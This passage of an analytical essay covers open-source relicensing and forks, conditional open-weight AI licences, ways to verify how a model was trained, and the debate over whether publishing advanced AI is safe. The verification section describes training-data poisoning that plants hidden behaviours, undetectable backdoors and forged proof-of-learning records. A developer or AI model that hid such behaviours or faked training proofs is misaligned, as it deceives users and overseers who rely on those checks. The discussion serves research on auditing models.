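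Later figures suggest that Valkey has lasted. In its first full year it had 52 regular contributors at 13 companies, as Foster (2025) reported in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. Forks usually decline soon after they start, but RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025.

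In *Community Erosion Post License Change*, Visser (2025) reports a less dramatic loss of contributors. Of the 24 people, employees included, who made at least one commit to Redis in the four months before the fork, 9 made none in the following year. Valkey still averaged 80 proposed code changes a month in 2025, against 42 for Redis. Visser's employer, Percona, supports Valkey, and Foster's research group belongs to the Linux Foundation, which hosts Valkey and OpenTofu, so neither is disinterested. But their counts come from public records that anyone can check.

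Most relicensed projects do not lose their outside contributors to a fork, as Redis did. Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026), in *Before and After the Switch*, examined the database MongoDB and the tools Kibana, Schema Registry and Terraform. They found no mass exodus of core outside contributors, and activity mostly stayed stable or fell modestly. The owners' employees made most of the commits both before and after the change. Foster cites MongoDB and Sentry, an error-tracking tool, as relicensed projects that never acquired a popular fork. An owner whose employees write most of the code can apparently relicense it without much resistance from contributors.

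Two of the three owners in Foster's main study partly reversed course by adding the AGPL as an option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Competition from the forks may have contributed, but the timing alone does not prove it. It is also unclear whether closing the code had made the owners richer. Foster cites an earlier RedMonk analysis of several relicensed projects, which found no evidence of an effect on the companies' financial results.

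The forks stopped the owners from controlling the only usable version, but they also protected the income of some of the world's largest companies. Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service and created OpenSearch to keep doing so. RedMonk counted 30 contributors from Amazon at Valkey, far more than from any other company. Sanfilippo, who returned to Redis in December 2024, asked whether it was too much to expect cloud companies to share some revenue. An open licence may stop one developer from keeping the benefits but still leave most of them with a bigger company, because the licence entitles nobody to a share of the proceeds.

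Techzine reported that Valkey's developers kept the permissive BSD licence even though some of them worried that code would flow in only one direction. Redis can use Valkey's improvements in its own product, but Redis's terms do not let Valkey publish Redis code under BSD. A copyleft licence would have prevented this one-way flow, but adopting one would have meant giving up the licence that Valkey had set out to preserve.

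The defender of forking in the 2010 thread had a more favourable example in OpenOffice, a free office suite whose developers had just left to form LibreOffice because they feared what its new custodian, Oracle, would do to users. Foster lists LibreOffice among the successful older forks, and notes that these were often led by people who already worked on the original. OpenSearch and OpenTofu began with few such people or none, but companies that depended on the software were willing to pay programmers to maintain it. Users who wanted to continue developing an AI model would need much more than programmers.

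### What published code leaves out

Someone who downloads a database program can run it on an ordinary server and get nearly everything it does. The code used to train an AI model is much less useful alone, because the recipient still has to collect the data and pay for the computing power to produce the weights. A developer can publish the weights too, but running a large model takes expensive machines, and building a better one takes staff who know how the last one was made. The developer also keeps its existing customers, who may not want to run a model themselves.

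The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, when the model ranked third in the world on performance benchmarks. Most people gain little from being able to download it, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and is too big for an ordinary computer. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* reports that most people will instead use it through Moonshot's subscription or through another company that has a licence agreement with Moonshot.

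A developer can even raise its prices after giving its model away. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published V4-Pro under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. It also raised its peak-hour charge for using the model by 350%, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on how Chinese developers are changing their licences. The licence allowed other companies to offer V4-Pro for less, but Huxiu attributes DeepSeek's power over the price to its lower running costs.

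Alibaba used open models to bring in customers for its cloud business. By January 2026 people had downloaded its Qwen models more than a billion times, and outside developers had made 113,000 variations of them. Alibaba's chief executive said that developers who ran Qwen on their own machines also needed the company's cloud computers for their finished products (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). The company's revenue from AI-related cloud products had grown at triple-digit rates for nine quarters in a row.

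Still, publishing weights gives away something of value. Cursor, an American coding-tool company worth $29.3 billion in late 2025, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, as Thorbecke notes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*. This resembles the hijacking in Lerner and Tirole's model, except that Moonshot had paid for the original work. Users also benefit. Kimi K3's list price is about a third of that of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Indian Express's *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*.

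Chinese developers have not found it easy to make money from open models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argues that they have far less capital than their American rivals and need revenue to pay for the next round of training. Their recent licences restrict who may sell access to their models, which suggests that they think competitors earn too much from the published weights. They would have no reason to impose these restrictions if releasing a model cost them nothing.

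### Open weights with conditions

Kimi K3's licence allows people to download, modify and use the model commercially. But a company that sells access to the model as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have total revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Moonshot has asked for as much as 30% of the revenue from the model, according to a person cited in an Indian Express article.

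The threshold is based on the size of the whole business. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models would owe nothing, while a huge cloud company might need an agreement as soon as it offered K3 to its first customer. A company that uses K3 only internally is exempt, whatever its size.

Meta has adopted a similar rule. In October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before selling access to the model.

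The open-source definition, which leaders of the movement agreed in 1998, does not permit such conditions. Among other things, it requires licences to let people redistribute a program without paying a fee and distribute modified versions without discrimination. A licence that treats companies differently according to their revenue and line of business does not meet the definition, even if it affects few companies.

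| Model | Licence | Can a large cloud company sell access without a separate agreement? | Do the terms meet the open-source definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | No | No |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | No | No |

The last column covers only the licence terms. The definition was written for source code, which programmers need to change a program. Someone with V4-Pro's weights can adapt the model, but an MIT licence on the weights does not oblige DeepSeek to supply the data or code it used to train them.

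Alibaba's licence terms vary with the size of the model. It released the relatively small Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache licence but put conditions on large businesses' use of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. A developer that wants to look open without giving up much revenue could do the same, so an observer should ask which models a company opens as well as how many. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has become more open. It prohibited all commercial use of its M2.7 model, then allowed it for M3 below a threshold of $20 million.

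These conditions resemble those of the licence Redis adopted in 2024. They reserve part of the benefit for the developer, but mostly at the expense of companies that would otherwise sell its work without paying. So far they have brought in little. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the threshold. A developer that announces its conditions on the day of release also treats outsiders better than one that promises to keep a permissive licence for ever and withdraws it six years later.

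### From open to closed

By the spring of 2026, two of the largest publishers of open weights had begun to close their best models. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025 and, according to Jordamøn, did the same with each later frontier model, including two of the three models it released within three days around the start of April (the third generated images). Alibaba said it would continue to publish models in "developer-friendly sizes".

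Meta had campaigned for open release for years and published the weights of its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The article linked the change to Meta's enormous spending on AI, which would have to start paying for itself, and quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, as saying the company planned to open future versions.

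Both companies then partly reversed course. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max with its conditions for large businesses. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop. Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

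The old licences worked as Lerner and Tirole described. People could still download and adapt the weights that Alibaba had published before it changed its policy, but they had no claim on the next version. When Alibaba kept the weights of its video model WAN 2.5 private, more than 100 developers endorsed a public request for them, but the company had not released them by April 2026.

An old model also loses value quickly. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, gave Muse Spark a score of 52 on its overall index in April 2026. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had published a year earlier, had scored 18. Valkey's programmers could keep pace with Redis from the day of the fork by writing code, but developing Llama 4 into a rival to Muse Spark would have required data, specialists and computing power on something like Meta's scale.

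A copyleft licence would not have stopped Meta or Alibaba from closing later models either. Copyleft restrains a developer when other people own part of the work, but these companies trained their main models themselves. Each is in the position of a sole owner, so it can publish one model under any terms it likes and sell the next as a closed product.

On 4 December 2026 Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* (2026) reported that DeepSeek might stop publishing its new models openly, citing risks that included cyberattacks. The company's MIT licence, which was the least restrictive of those for the leading models, lets anyone who already has V4-Pro continue to run it, change it and sell access to it. The licence does not oblige DeepSeek to release a successor or to show that its stated reason is the real one.

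## What can outsiders check in published code and model weights?

Outsiders can read published code, whatever the licence allows them to do with it. With ordinary software, reading the code carefully can greatly reduce how much they need to trust the author. The weights of an AI model are much less help, because nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do, and outsiders usually cannot confirm how the developer produced them.

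### What a reader learns from ordinary code

Suppose a company says that its messaging program never uploads a user's address book. A programmer with the source code can find the instructions that open the address book, trace the contents and see whether any of them are sent over the network. Once a competent programmer has done this, there is little need to rely on the company's word.

People run a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler makes from source code. A dishonest company could therefore publish clean source code and distribute a file made from something else. Programmers can guard against this with a reproducible build, which fixes the conditions of compilation so precisely that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. If even one person gets a file that differs from the distributed one, they can expose the company, so this also protects users who never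 check.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of published code still have to trust the build tools, other people's code inside the program and the thoroughness of reviewers. Some serious flaws have remained in public code for years. The paper also cites a 2011 comparison by Guido Schryen that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their vulnerabilities. This finding counts against Hibbard's and Cascio's hope that many readers will catch what a few miss. It is weaker evidence about good faith, because most vulnerabilities are mistakes, and a company caught planting one deliberately has far more to lose than one that made a mistake.

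### Why a trained model is different

Outsiders can learn little about a language model's behaviour from the code that runs it, because that behaviour depends mostly on the weights. The training code is more informative because it shows what the developer rewarded. But what the model learned from those rewards is stored in the weights, and no reader can work out how the model will behave by reading them.

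Zingg and colleagues, four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, reviewed the research on what this means for security and trust. They distinguish four kinds of adversary. A user may try to get harmful answers out of a model, or hide instructions on a web page for it to read. An outsider may plant malicious material where developers collect training data, or pass off an altered copy of the model as the original. An employee may tamper with the data, code or weights against the employer's wishes. The developer itself may release a model that works against the people who use it. They argue that open source can help against the equivalents of all four in ordinary software, but that this does not carry over to language models.

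Someone judging a developer's good faith will worry mainly that the developer is malicious. Employees matter too, because a company's sincere assurance about its model can be false if an employee has tampered with the model.

The table summarises their comparison of how much users must trust the developer. A fully open model is one whose developer has published the weights, training data and training code.

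| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | Everything, from the training to which model answers them | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data conceal nothing harmful | In principle little; in practice, the reviewers, the build tools and other people's code |
| What users can check | The model's answers to their own questions and tests | Also the code, the data and the weights, and roughly whether parts of the training can be repeated | The code, and by rebuilding it, whether the program came from it |
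| What a malicious developer must do | Avoid obvious misbehaviour and pass any required audits | Also hide its changes from people who inspect the data, code and weights | Make harmful code look harmless, or hide it in the build tools |

Zingg and colleagues conclude that even with a fully open model, users have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data and code. Few organisations could afford to train the model again and compare the results, and the results would not match even if the developer had been honest.

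Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the total. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. If it adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and each step of training builds on the last, so small differences grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) compared three types of graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. Training gave different results on each type, even with the same software, the same random seed and settings meant to make results repeatable.

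A developer could therefore publish a respectable dataset, train on something else as well, and explain any mismatch as rounding.

Even if outsiders could be sure that the training data were genuine, they would still have to find anything harmful in them. The training sets of leading models are too large for people or software to search in enough depth. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which a few planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, one that appears only in particular circumstances. Theorists have also proved that a developer could in principle plant hidden behaviours that nobody could detect, even with access to the weights. Finding harmful documents might not prove that the developer planted them deliberately, because it could say that it had gathered them from the web without knowing what they were.

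The term "fully open" is also used loosely. Zingg and colleagues apply it to models whose developers have published most but not all of the training data, which leaves a gap if a few documents can matter. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and those pages can change. Many also train on text written by another model, which may be closed and can pass on traits to the model being trained.

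Finding a flaw in a model is also less useful than finding one in ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a program by changing a few lines, but the only sure way to remove a hidden behaviour from a model is to train it again. Even then, the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Ways to prove how a model was trained

Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to show that its weights came from the training it describes. These methods differ mainly in the resources they require and in whom the user has to trust instead of the developer.

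*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that the developer save the weights at intervals during training and record which data it used in between. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next one and compares its result with the saved weights. Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept any result that is close enough, which leaves room for forgery. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues produced false records that passed the check, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. The team, which included all seven of the original paper's authors, concluded that nobody could make the check provably robust without a better understanding of how training works.

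Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their version of verifiable training, the developer calculates more precisely than the final weights require, rounds as it goes and records which way it rounded whenever another chip might round the other way. An auditor who repeats the training with those rounding choices gets identical weights. Each side then computes hashes of its saved weights, which are short fingerprints that change if any of the numbers change. If the final hashes differ, the two sides find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the stretch of training in dispute, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved points. A judge can then see who is right by repeating only the short stretch of training that led to that disagreement.

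Checking a model's training by repeating it worked for an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning (further training) of a language model with 117 million. But it requires a trusted auditor with enough computing power to repeat the whole training run.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the auditor's work among many people. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that makes different kinds of chip do arithmetic in one fixed order. It then trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters and published the data, the training code, the weights at every hundredth step and hashes for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. The run's 80,957 steps took 48 GPUs about four weeks, so a single GPU working at the same speed would need more than three years to replay them all. They plan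 for many volunteers to certify a few steps each, but nothing ensures that the volunteers will cover the whole run.

Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software. Gensyn's model was trained on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 model from the research institute Ai2, and it scored lower on most tests. The arithmetic library is proprietary, so an auditor who uses Gensyn's tools still relies partly on Gensyn.

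A cheaper approach is to check a random sample of the training as it happens. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, run a program alongside the training that records fingerprints of the weights and data at each update in a signed log, and replays some of the updates. If each update has a probability p of being replayed and the developer falsifies k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

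1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each training update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one false update is 63% when there are 100 of them, 95% when there are 300, and only 1% when there is one. Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of updates and caught nearly all tampering on a scale that other research had found harmful. However, their tests spread the tampering evenly over the training run, and tampering confined to a few updates would escape more often. Their largest model had 2.02 billion parameters, and the checks lengthened its training by at most 19%.

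The log can also help a developer that publishes only its weights, because outsiders can use it to check whether particular test questions were in the training data. But the program that signs the log runs on the developer's own machines, so Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or alter it.

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust. They show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the developer can keep its data and weights secret, and users rely on mathematics instead of an auditor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model gave an answer, that every training step followed the declared procedure, or that the training had some narrower property.

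Proofs of training can take a long time to generate. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving training, needed a little under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image network. At that rate, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, even if each step were no harder to prove than a step for the much smaller image network.

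*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs, without covering how it was trained. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which prevents it from changing them. An auditor chooses the test material only after that, so the developer cannot tailor the model to it. The developer then runs the test in private and proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A company could use this method to prove what a secret model can do without publishing its weights or code. The proof would not reveal what the company had trained it on.

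Attested training relies on secure hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this hardware encrypts a protected area of memory, so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it or alter it undetected. The chip also signs a measurement of the software loaded there, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. For attested training, the software adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced, which users can compare with the published files. Users then have to trust the chip maker and the security of its hardware instead of the developer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

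Zingg and colleagues report that attested training has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. *Laminator* (2024), one of the systems they cite, was a proof of concept on Intel processors. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside secure hardware is still generally impractical. Both propose running the heavy computation on ordinary chips and recomputing samples of it on secure ones. Some NVIDIA GPUs now offer the same kind of protection as secure processors, so Zingg and colleagues think the size limit may soon disappear.

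| Method | Size of model in the work described | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Small image classifiers | That the developer has not exploited the tolerance |
| Retraining by an auditor (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | The auditor |
| Replaying single steps (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | That volunteers cover enough steps; Gensyn's library |
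| Signed log with spot checks (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | The signing program on the developer's machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (*zkDL*) | 10 million | The cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge proof of test scores (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | The cryptography, and the auditor's choice of tests |
| Attested training | Small models and fine-tuning | The chip maker and its hardware |

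Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in the table whose training anyone checked. Even if the methods eventually work on models that large, they will prove only where the weights came from. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can rule out undisclosed data but does not remove a model's biases. Someone would still have to work out what the model had learned from the disclosed data.

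### What open weights are good for

Someone who downloads a model's weights knows that the model they test is the model they will use. A company that offers a closed model over the internet can replace or alter it at any time, so the model a researcher tested last month may not be the one answering customers today. Researchers can look for signs of a change in its answers, but they cannot be sure. A zero-knowledge proof could establish which model gave an answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered one, and that the cost for leading models was far too high for commercial use.

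If developers publish a model's code but not its weights, outsiders have to train the model again before they can use it or compare it with others. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed papers on AI models that analyse satellite images and similar data, and found that 39% came with no weights. About half of those papers did come with code. If SIAI had promised in 2010 to release only its source code, outsiders might have been in the same position, depending on what kind of system it built.

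Outsiders who have a model's weights can repeat the developer's tests and run others that the developer left out. Donaghy and colleagues wanted to compare their model with OLMo 2, but Ai2 had not published results for five of the ten tasks in a standard set. They downloaded OLMo 2's public weights and ran the tests themselves, without asking Ai2 for help. On a test of general knowledge they got 26.9, exactly the score that Ai2 had reported, and they could then calculate the missing average, 61.5.

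Some researchers publish models from which they say they have removed the influence of particular training data, which is called unlearning. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (September 2026) reports an audit of 263 released sets of weights, which found that the published measures of success varied from one set to another for reasons other than traces of the removed data. The audit required the weights as well as the published numbers, and anyone who doubts the result can download the same weights and repeat the analysis.

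Neither case exposed bad faith or involved a leading company's main product. They are evidence that openness helps outsiders check measurements, which is much easier than finding something a developer has tried to hide.

Open weights also let researchers study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. Some use this to look for hidden behaviours, with mixed results. Zingg and colleagues report that several detectors work but often miss behaviours that have no specific trigger. Much of what people know about the weaknesses of closed models also comes from research on open ones.

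Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* that openness encourages accountability by letting anyone examine a model without a central decision-maker's approval. They classified 40 prominent language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that developers had opened the weights of many but kept most of the training data and safety tests closed. Outsiders could freely examine the models with open weights, but they had little with which to check what the developers said about the training.

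Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness does much to keep developers honest through fear of discovery when the chance of detection is low.

People may somewhat underrate how much publishing weights deters a developer from hiding something harmful in them. A developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, so it has to fear detection methods invented later as well as those that exist now. A company that expects to be in business in ten years has more reason to worry about this than one that plans to make money quickly. But if the company can blame a harmful document on the web page it came from, being found out may do it little harm.

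### Which claims can outsiders check?

The next table shows what a capable outsider can establish at each level of openness. "Replayable" means the developer has also made it possible to check the training exactly, as Gensyn did.

| Claim | Closed model | Open weights | Fully open | Fully open and replayable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is the model you are using | Only indirectly | Yes, if you run it yourself | Yes, if you run it yourself | Yes, if you run it yourself |
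| It can do what the developer says | Partly, by testing whatever the developer serves | Yes, but it may have trained on the test questions | Yes, and outsiders can search the published data for the questions | Yes, and outsiders can confirm that no other data went in |
| It learned from the data the developer describes | No | No | Outsiders can read the data but cannot confirm the link | Yes, for the steps that someone replays |
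| It has no hidden behaviour | No | No, though a search may find some | No, though there is more to search | No, but outsiders can rule out undisclosed data |
| The developer means well | No | No | No | No |

Publishing a model's weights helps outside testing the most. Publishing the data and code as well gives outsiders more to study, but with present methods it adds less certainty about how the model was trained than it seems to, because a developer could publish material it never used. An examiner who sees the data and code in confidence, such as a government auditor, faces the same problem.

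These limits apply to outsiders who have no special tools from the developer. A closed company could use a method like that of Liang and colleagues to prove its model's test scores more firmly than many open developers now can, because the auditor would choose the questions after the company had fixed the weights. What outsiders can check depends on the evidence a developer provides, and publishing code and weights is only one way to provide it.

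Outsiders cannot check a developer's intentions, however much it publishes, because the files do not contain them. Training code can reveal that a model was rewarded for favouring the developer's products, which would be good evidence of self-dealing. If the code contains no such reward, outsiders learn something about that model, but not who will receive the profits from it or what the company will do with the next one. Someone who feared in 2010 that a developer would "run off into the sunset" could not have found out by reading all of its code.

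## Does publishing advanced AI make the world safer or more dangerous?

Publishing an AI system gives it to people whose intentions nobody has examined, and some of them may be less careful than its developer. In the 2010 LessWrong thread, one critic thought this made open-source AGI "disastrously bad". A defender replied that secrecy was worse because it could give a disreputable organisation a lasting advantage. They were arguing about a hypothetical system, but researchers have since measured some effects of publishing powerful models.

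### The many-launchers argument

The critic argued that people who receive the source code of a nearly finished AGI can check it for errors, but they can also launch it, perhaps after changing its goals to suit themselves. Once the code is published, each holder, rather than a single organisation, decides whether the safety measures are good enough, and "the hastiest party's AGI wins". The critic would have let only trustworthy people study the code, without letting them take it away.

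Suppose that each of n holders has a probability p of launching an unsafe system, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder of an advanced AI system has an independent 5% chance of causing harm. With 20 holders, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 64%, compared with 5% for a single holder. None of the 20 is less careful than the original developer, so all the added danger comes from the number of people deciding.

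The independence assumption matters because holders of the same published design would probably share some of its flaws, which lowers the chance that at least one launch goes wrong. If half of each holder's 5% risk came from a flaw in the common design and half from the holder's own carelessness, that chance would be about 41%. If all the risk came from the common flaw, the chance would stay at 5% however many people had copies, but the flaw would make every copy unsafe at once. Bostrom considers shared flaws more likely under openness, because laboratories can reuse one another's code.

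Competition raises the risk, because a holder who expects somebody else to launch first has a reason to hurry. If competition among 20 holders raised each one's chance of an unsafe launch from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one unsafe launch would be 88%.

### Would sharing even out power?

The defender thought there would be a race to build machine intelligence whether or not people shared code, and that sharing made it less likely that anyone would get far ahead. The thread's other replies, that users can fork an abusive project and that well-meaning groups can cooperate, also depend on good people having the code. Cooperation is the more direct answer to the critic, because careful groups that pooled their work might finish before a hasty outsider. But the outsider could use anything the careful groups published, and would not have to spend time making it safe.

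The critic then listed four conditions that must all hold for sharing to protect against a dominant bad organisation, and gave each a probability.

| Condition | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| AI never reaches a point at which it improves itself explosively | 0.4 |
| Everyone has to share, so no bad organisation can add secret improvements to the public code | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs keep a stable balance of power at every stage of their development | 0.05 |
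| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 |

The last condition matters because reckless developers would have an advantage if they could gain power by giving up stable goals.

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2%. They are probably related, since a balance of power would be easier to keep without explosive self-improvement. That could raise the figure, but not above 5%, because the chance that all four hold cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one does.

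The defender rejected most of this analysis, though not out of optimism about the conditions. The defender assumed that machine intelligence would speed up its own development, and thought the critic's implied 80% chance that some organisations would keep their code secret was far too low. The defender claimed only that open source was more likely than secrecy to lead to an even balance of power. If one team was going to win anyway, the defender wanted the best possible preparation, and did not think a policy of "trust us" could provide it.

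The critic's estimate does not refute this claim, because the critic gave no matching estimate for secrecy. Sharing could fail 99.8% of the time and still be the better policy if secrecy failed more often or more disastrously. Comparing the two requires an estimate of the chance that the winner of a secret race would be both trustworthy and competent.

### Hibbard and Goertzel on misuse

Hibbard recognised in 2008 that an open design might help "malicious and incompetent people" to build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people would have to build better AIs, which could then prevent the harmful ones. He expected them to succeed because liberal democracies led the world in science and technology, and their governments controlled far more technological resources than any other institution. He also expected them to have time, because people would get used to household robots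 and talking computers before human-level AI arrived, and that AI might then spend years or decades learning before its intelligence grew explosively.

His answer works only if defenders can stop attackers, and even more capable defenders cannot always do so. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely it is that one of them will release it.

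In 2016 Hibbard replied to the article *Should AI Be Open?*, which had objected that open source would show careless or malicious people how to build dangerous AI. He thought the first human-level AI would need computers that only a few institutions had, and would already use them fairly efficiently, so it was unlikely to suddenly become vastly more intelligent. He also thought a secret project would be hard to hide, and that governments could stop it if the public opposed secrecy strongly enough. Finally, he asked how anyone would know that "Dr. Good", the article's trustworthy developer, could really be trusted.

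Hibbard most feared manipulation, in which an AI subtly persuades people during ordinary conversations on behalf of whoever is paying for it. Trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misrepresent what its emissions software did, and he wanted the public to be as angry about secret AI projects as Volkswagen's customers were about being misled.

Hibbard predicted that a few large AI systems would dominate, because intelligence would earn money and money would buy more intelligence. The defender in the 2010 thread, by contrast, expected many equally powerful parties to have AI. Hibbard wanted openness so that the public could supervise the systems' owners. To do that, people need to know how the systems work and what their owners use them for, but they don't all need to be able to run one.

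Hibbard's argument about detection is also stronger for the builders of the first such system than for people who later run copies of it. According to *Open-weight models*, a running summary by the AI research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were matching leading models within a year as of August 2025. Governments could not find the users of such a model by looking for unusually large computers.

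Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the article that Hibbard was defending, conceded in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that any particular AGI might be safer with a small, well-chosen group. But he argued that open development would produce a different kind of AGI. A diverse group of contributors without commercial goals would notice risks that a company overlooked, and an altruistic group could still fork the code and perfect its own version. He compared the danger of a malicious group obtaining an AGI with the dangers of a mistake by a well-meaning group and a mistake by a group with narrow commercial or military aims. Openness probably increases the danger from malicious groups, but it could reduce the other two if it leads to a more robust system.

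Goertzel also expected secrets to leak, because building an AGI would probably take years and combine many components, and large companies lose employees all the time. He accepted that if a single trick were enough to build one, a trustworthy group would have a reasonable argument for hiding it. He did not claim to have a "simple, knockout argument" for openness, and he said his opponents did not have one for secrecy.

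Goertzel's argument is about systems that outsiders help to build. Outsiders can run and alter Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they did not help make it robust. A release like that carries the risk of misuse he was willing to accept, but much less of the benefit he expected.

### Bostrom on racing and monopoly

Bostrom divides the long-term question into two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who have it to use it for the common good. He expects openness about code and science to make the control problem harder, because it would narrow the gaps between competitors.

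Suppose a developer has a working AI but needs another six months to make it safe. It can take that time if its rivals are a year behind, but if they have the same algorithms and are only weeks behind, it may lose its lead to one that skips the safety work. A developer would also need a large lead to use a safety measure that made its AI a hundred times slower.

Openness has mixed effects on the political problem. It reduces the chance that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". However, openness also reduces the chance that a single authority will emerge that can coordinate everyone, and such an authority might be necessary if some future technology gave attackers a lasting advantage.

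Openness does not always prevent a small group from taking control. In Bostrom's simple model, building an AI requires k key ideas. A lone researcher has a probability p of finding each idea in the time available, and a large group has a higher probability, q. If everyone works in secret, the large group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. With invented values of 10% for p and 60% for q, that makes it 216 times as likely when there are three ideas to find. If other people have already published two of them, the large group is only six times as likely to find the last one. Publication therefore gives small groups, including any that are selfish or careless, a much better chance. But if computing power is scarcer than ideas, publication favours governments and companies that are already rich.

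Bostrom's assessment varies with what a developer shares.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Mostly beneficial while advanced AI is far off, but likely to intensify the race near the end |
| Data | Its effect on who gains power is hard to judge, because it depends on which data matter most at the time |
| Safety methods and analyses of risk | Good, as long as sharing them does not reveal too much else |
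| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because society can prepare better but the race may intensify |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush |

These judgements depend partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might welcome openness because it brings powerful AI sooner, and that AI might help people live longer. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will worry more about a catastrophe that prevents those generations from existing, and Bostrom thinks the tighter race counts against openness from this point of view.

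Bostrom points out that openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits if the developer can reverse it. This is a problem for the plan the table might suggest, in which a developer publishes its code now and stops when AI becomes dangerous. People who fear capture want openness most once the AI is powerful enough to be worth capturing, which is when he thinks publishing the code would be most dangerous. They could still ask the developer to be open about its goals and plans, which he favours at every stage.

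### How far behind are open-weight models?

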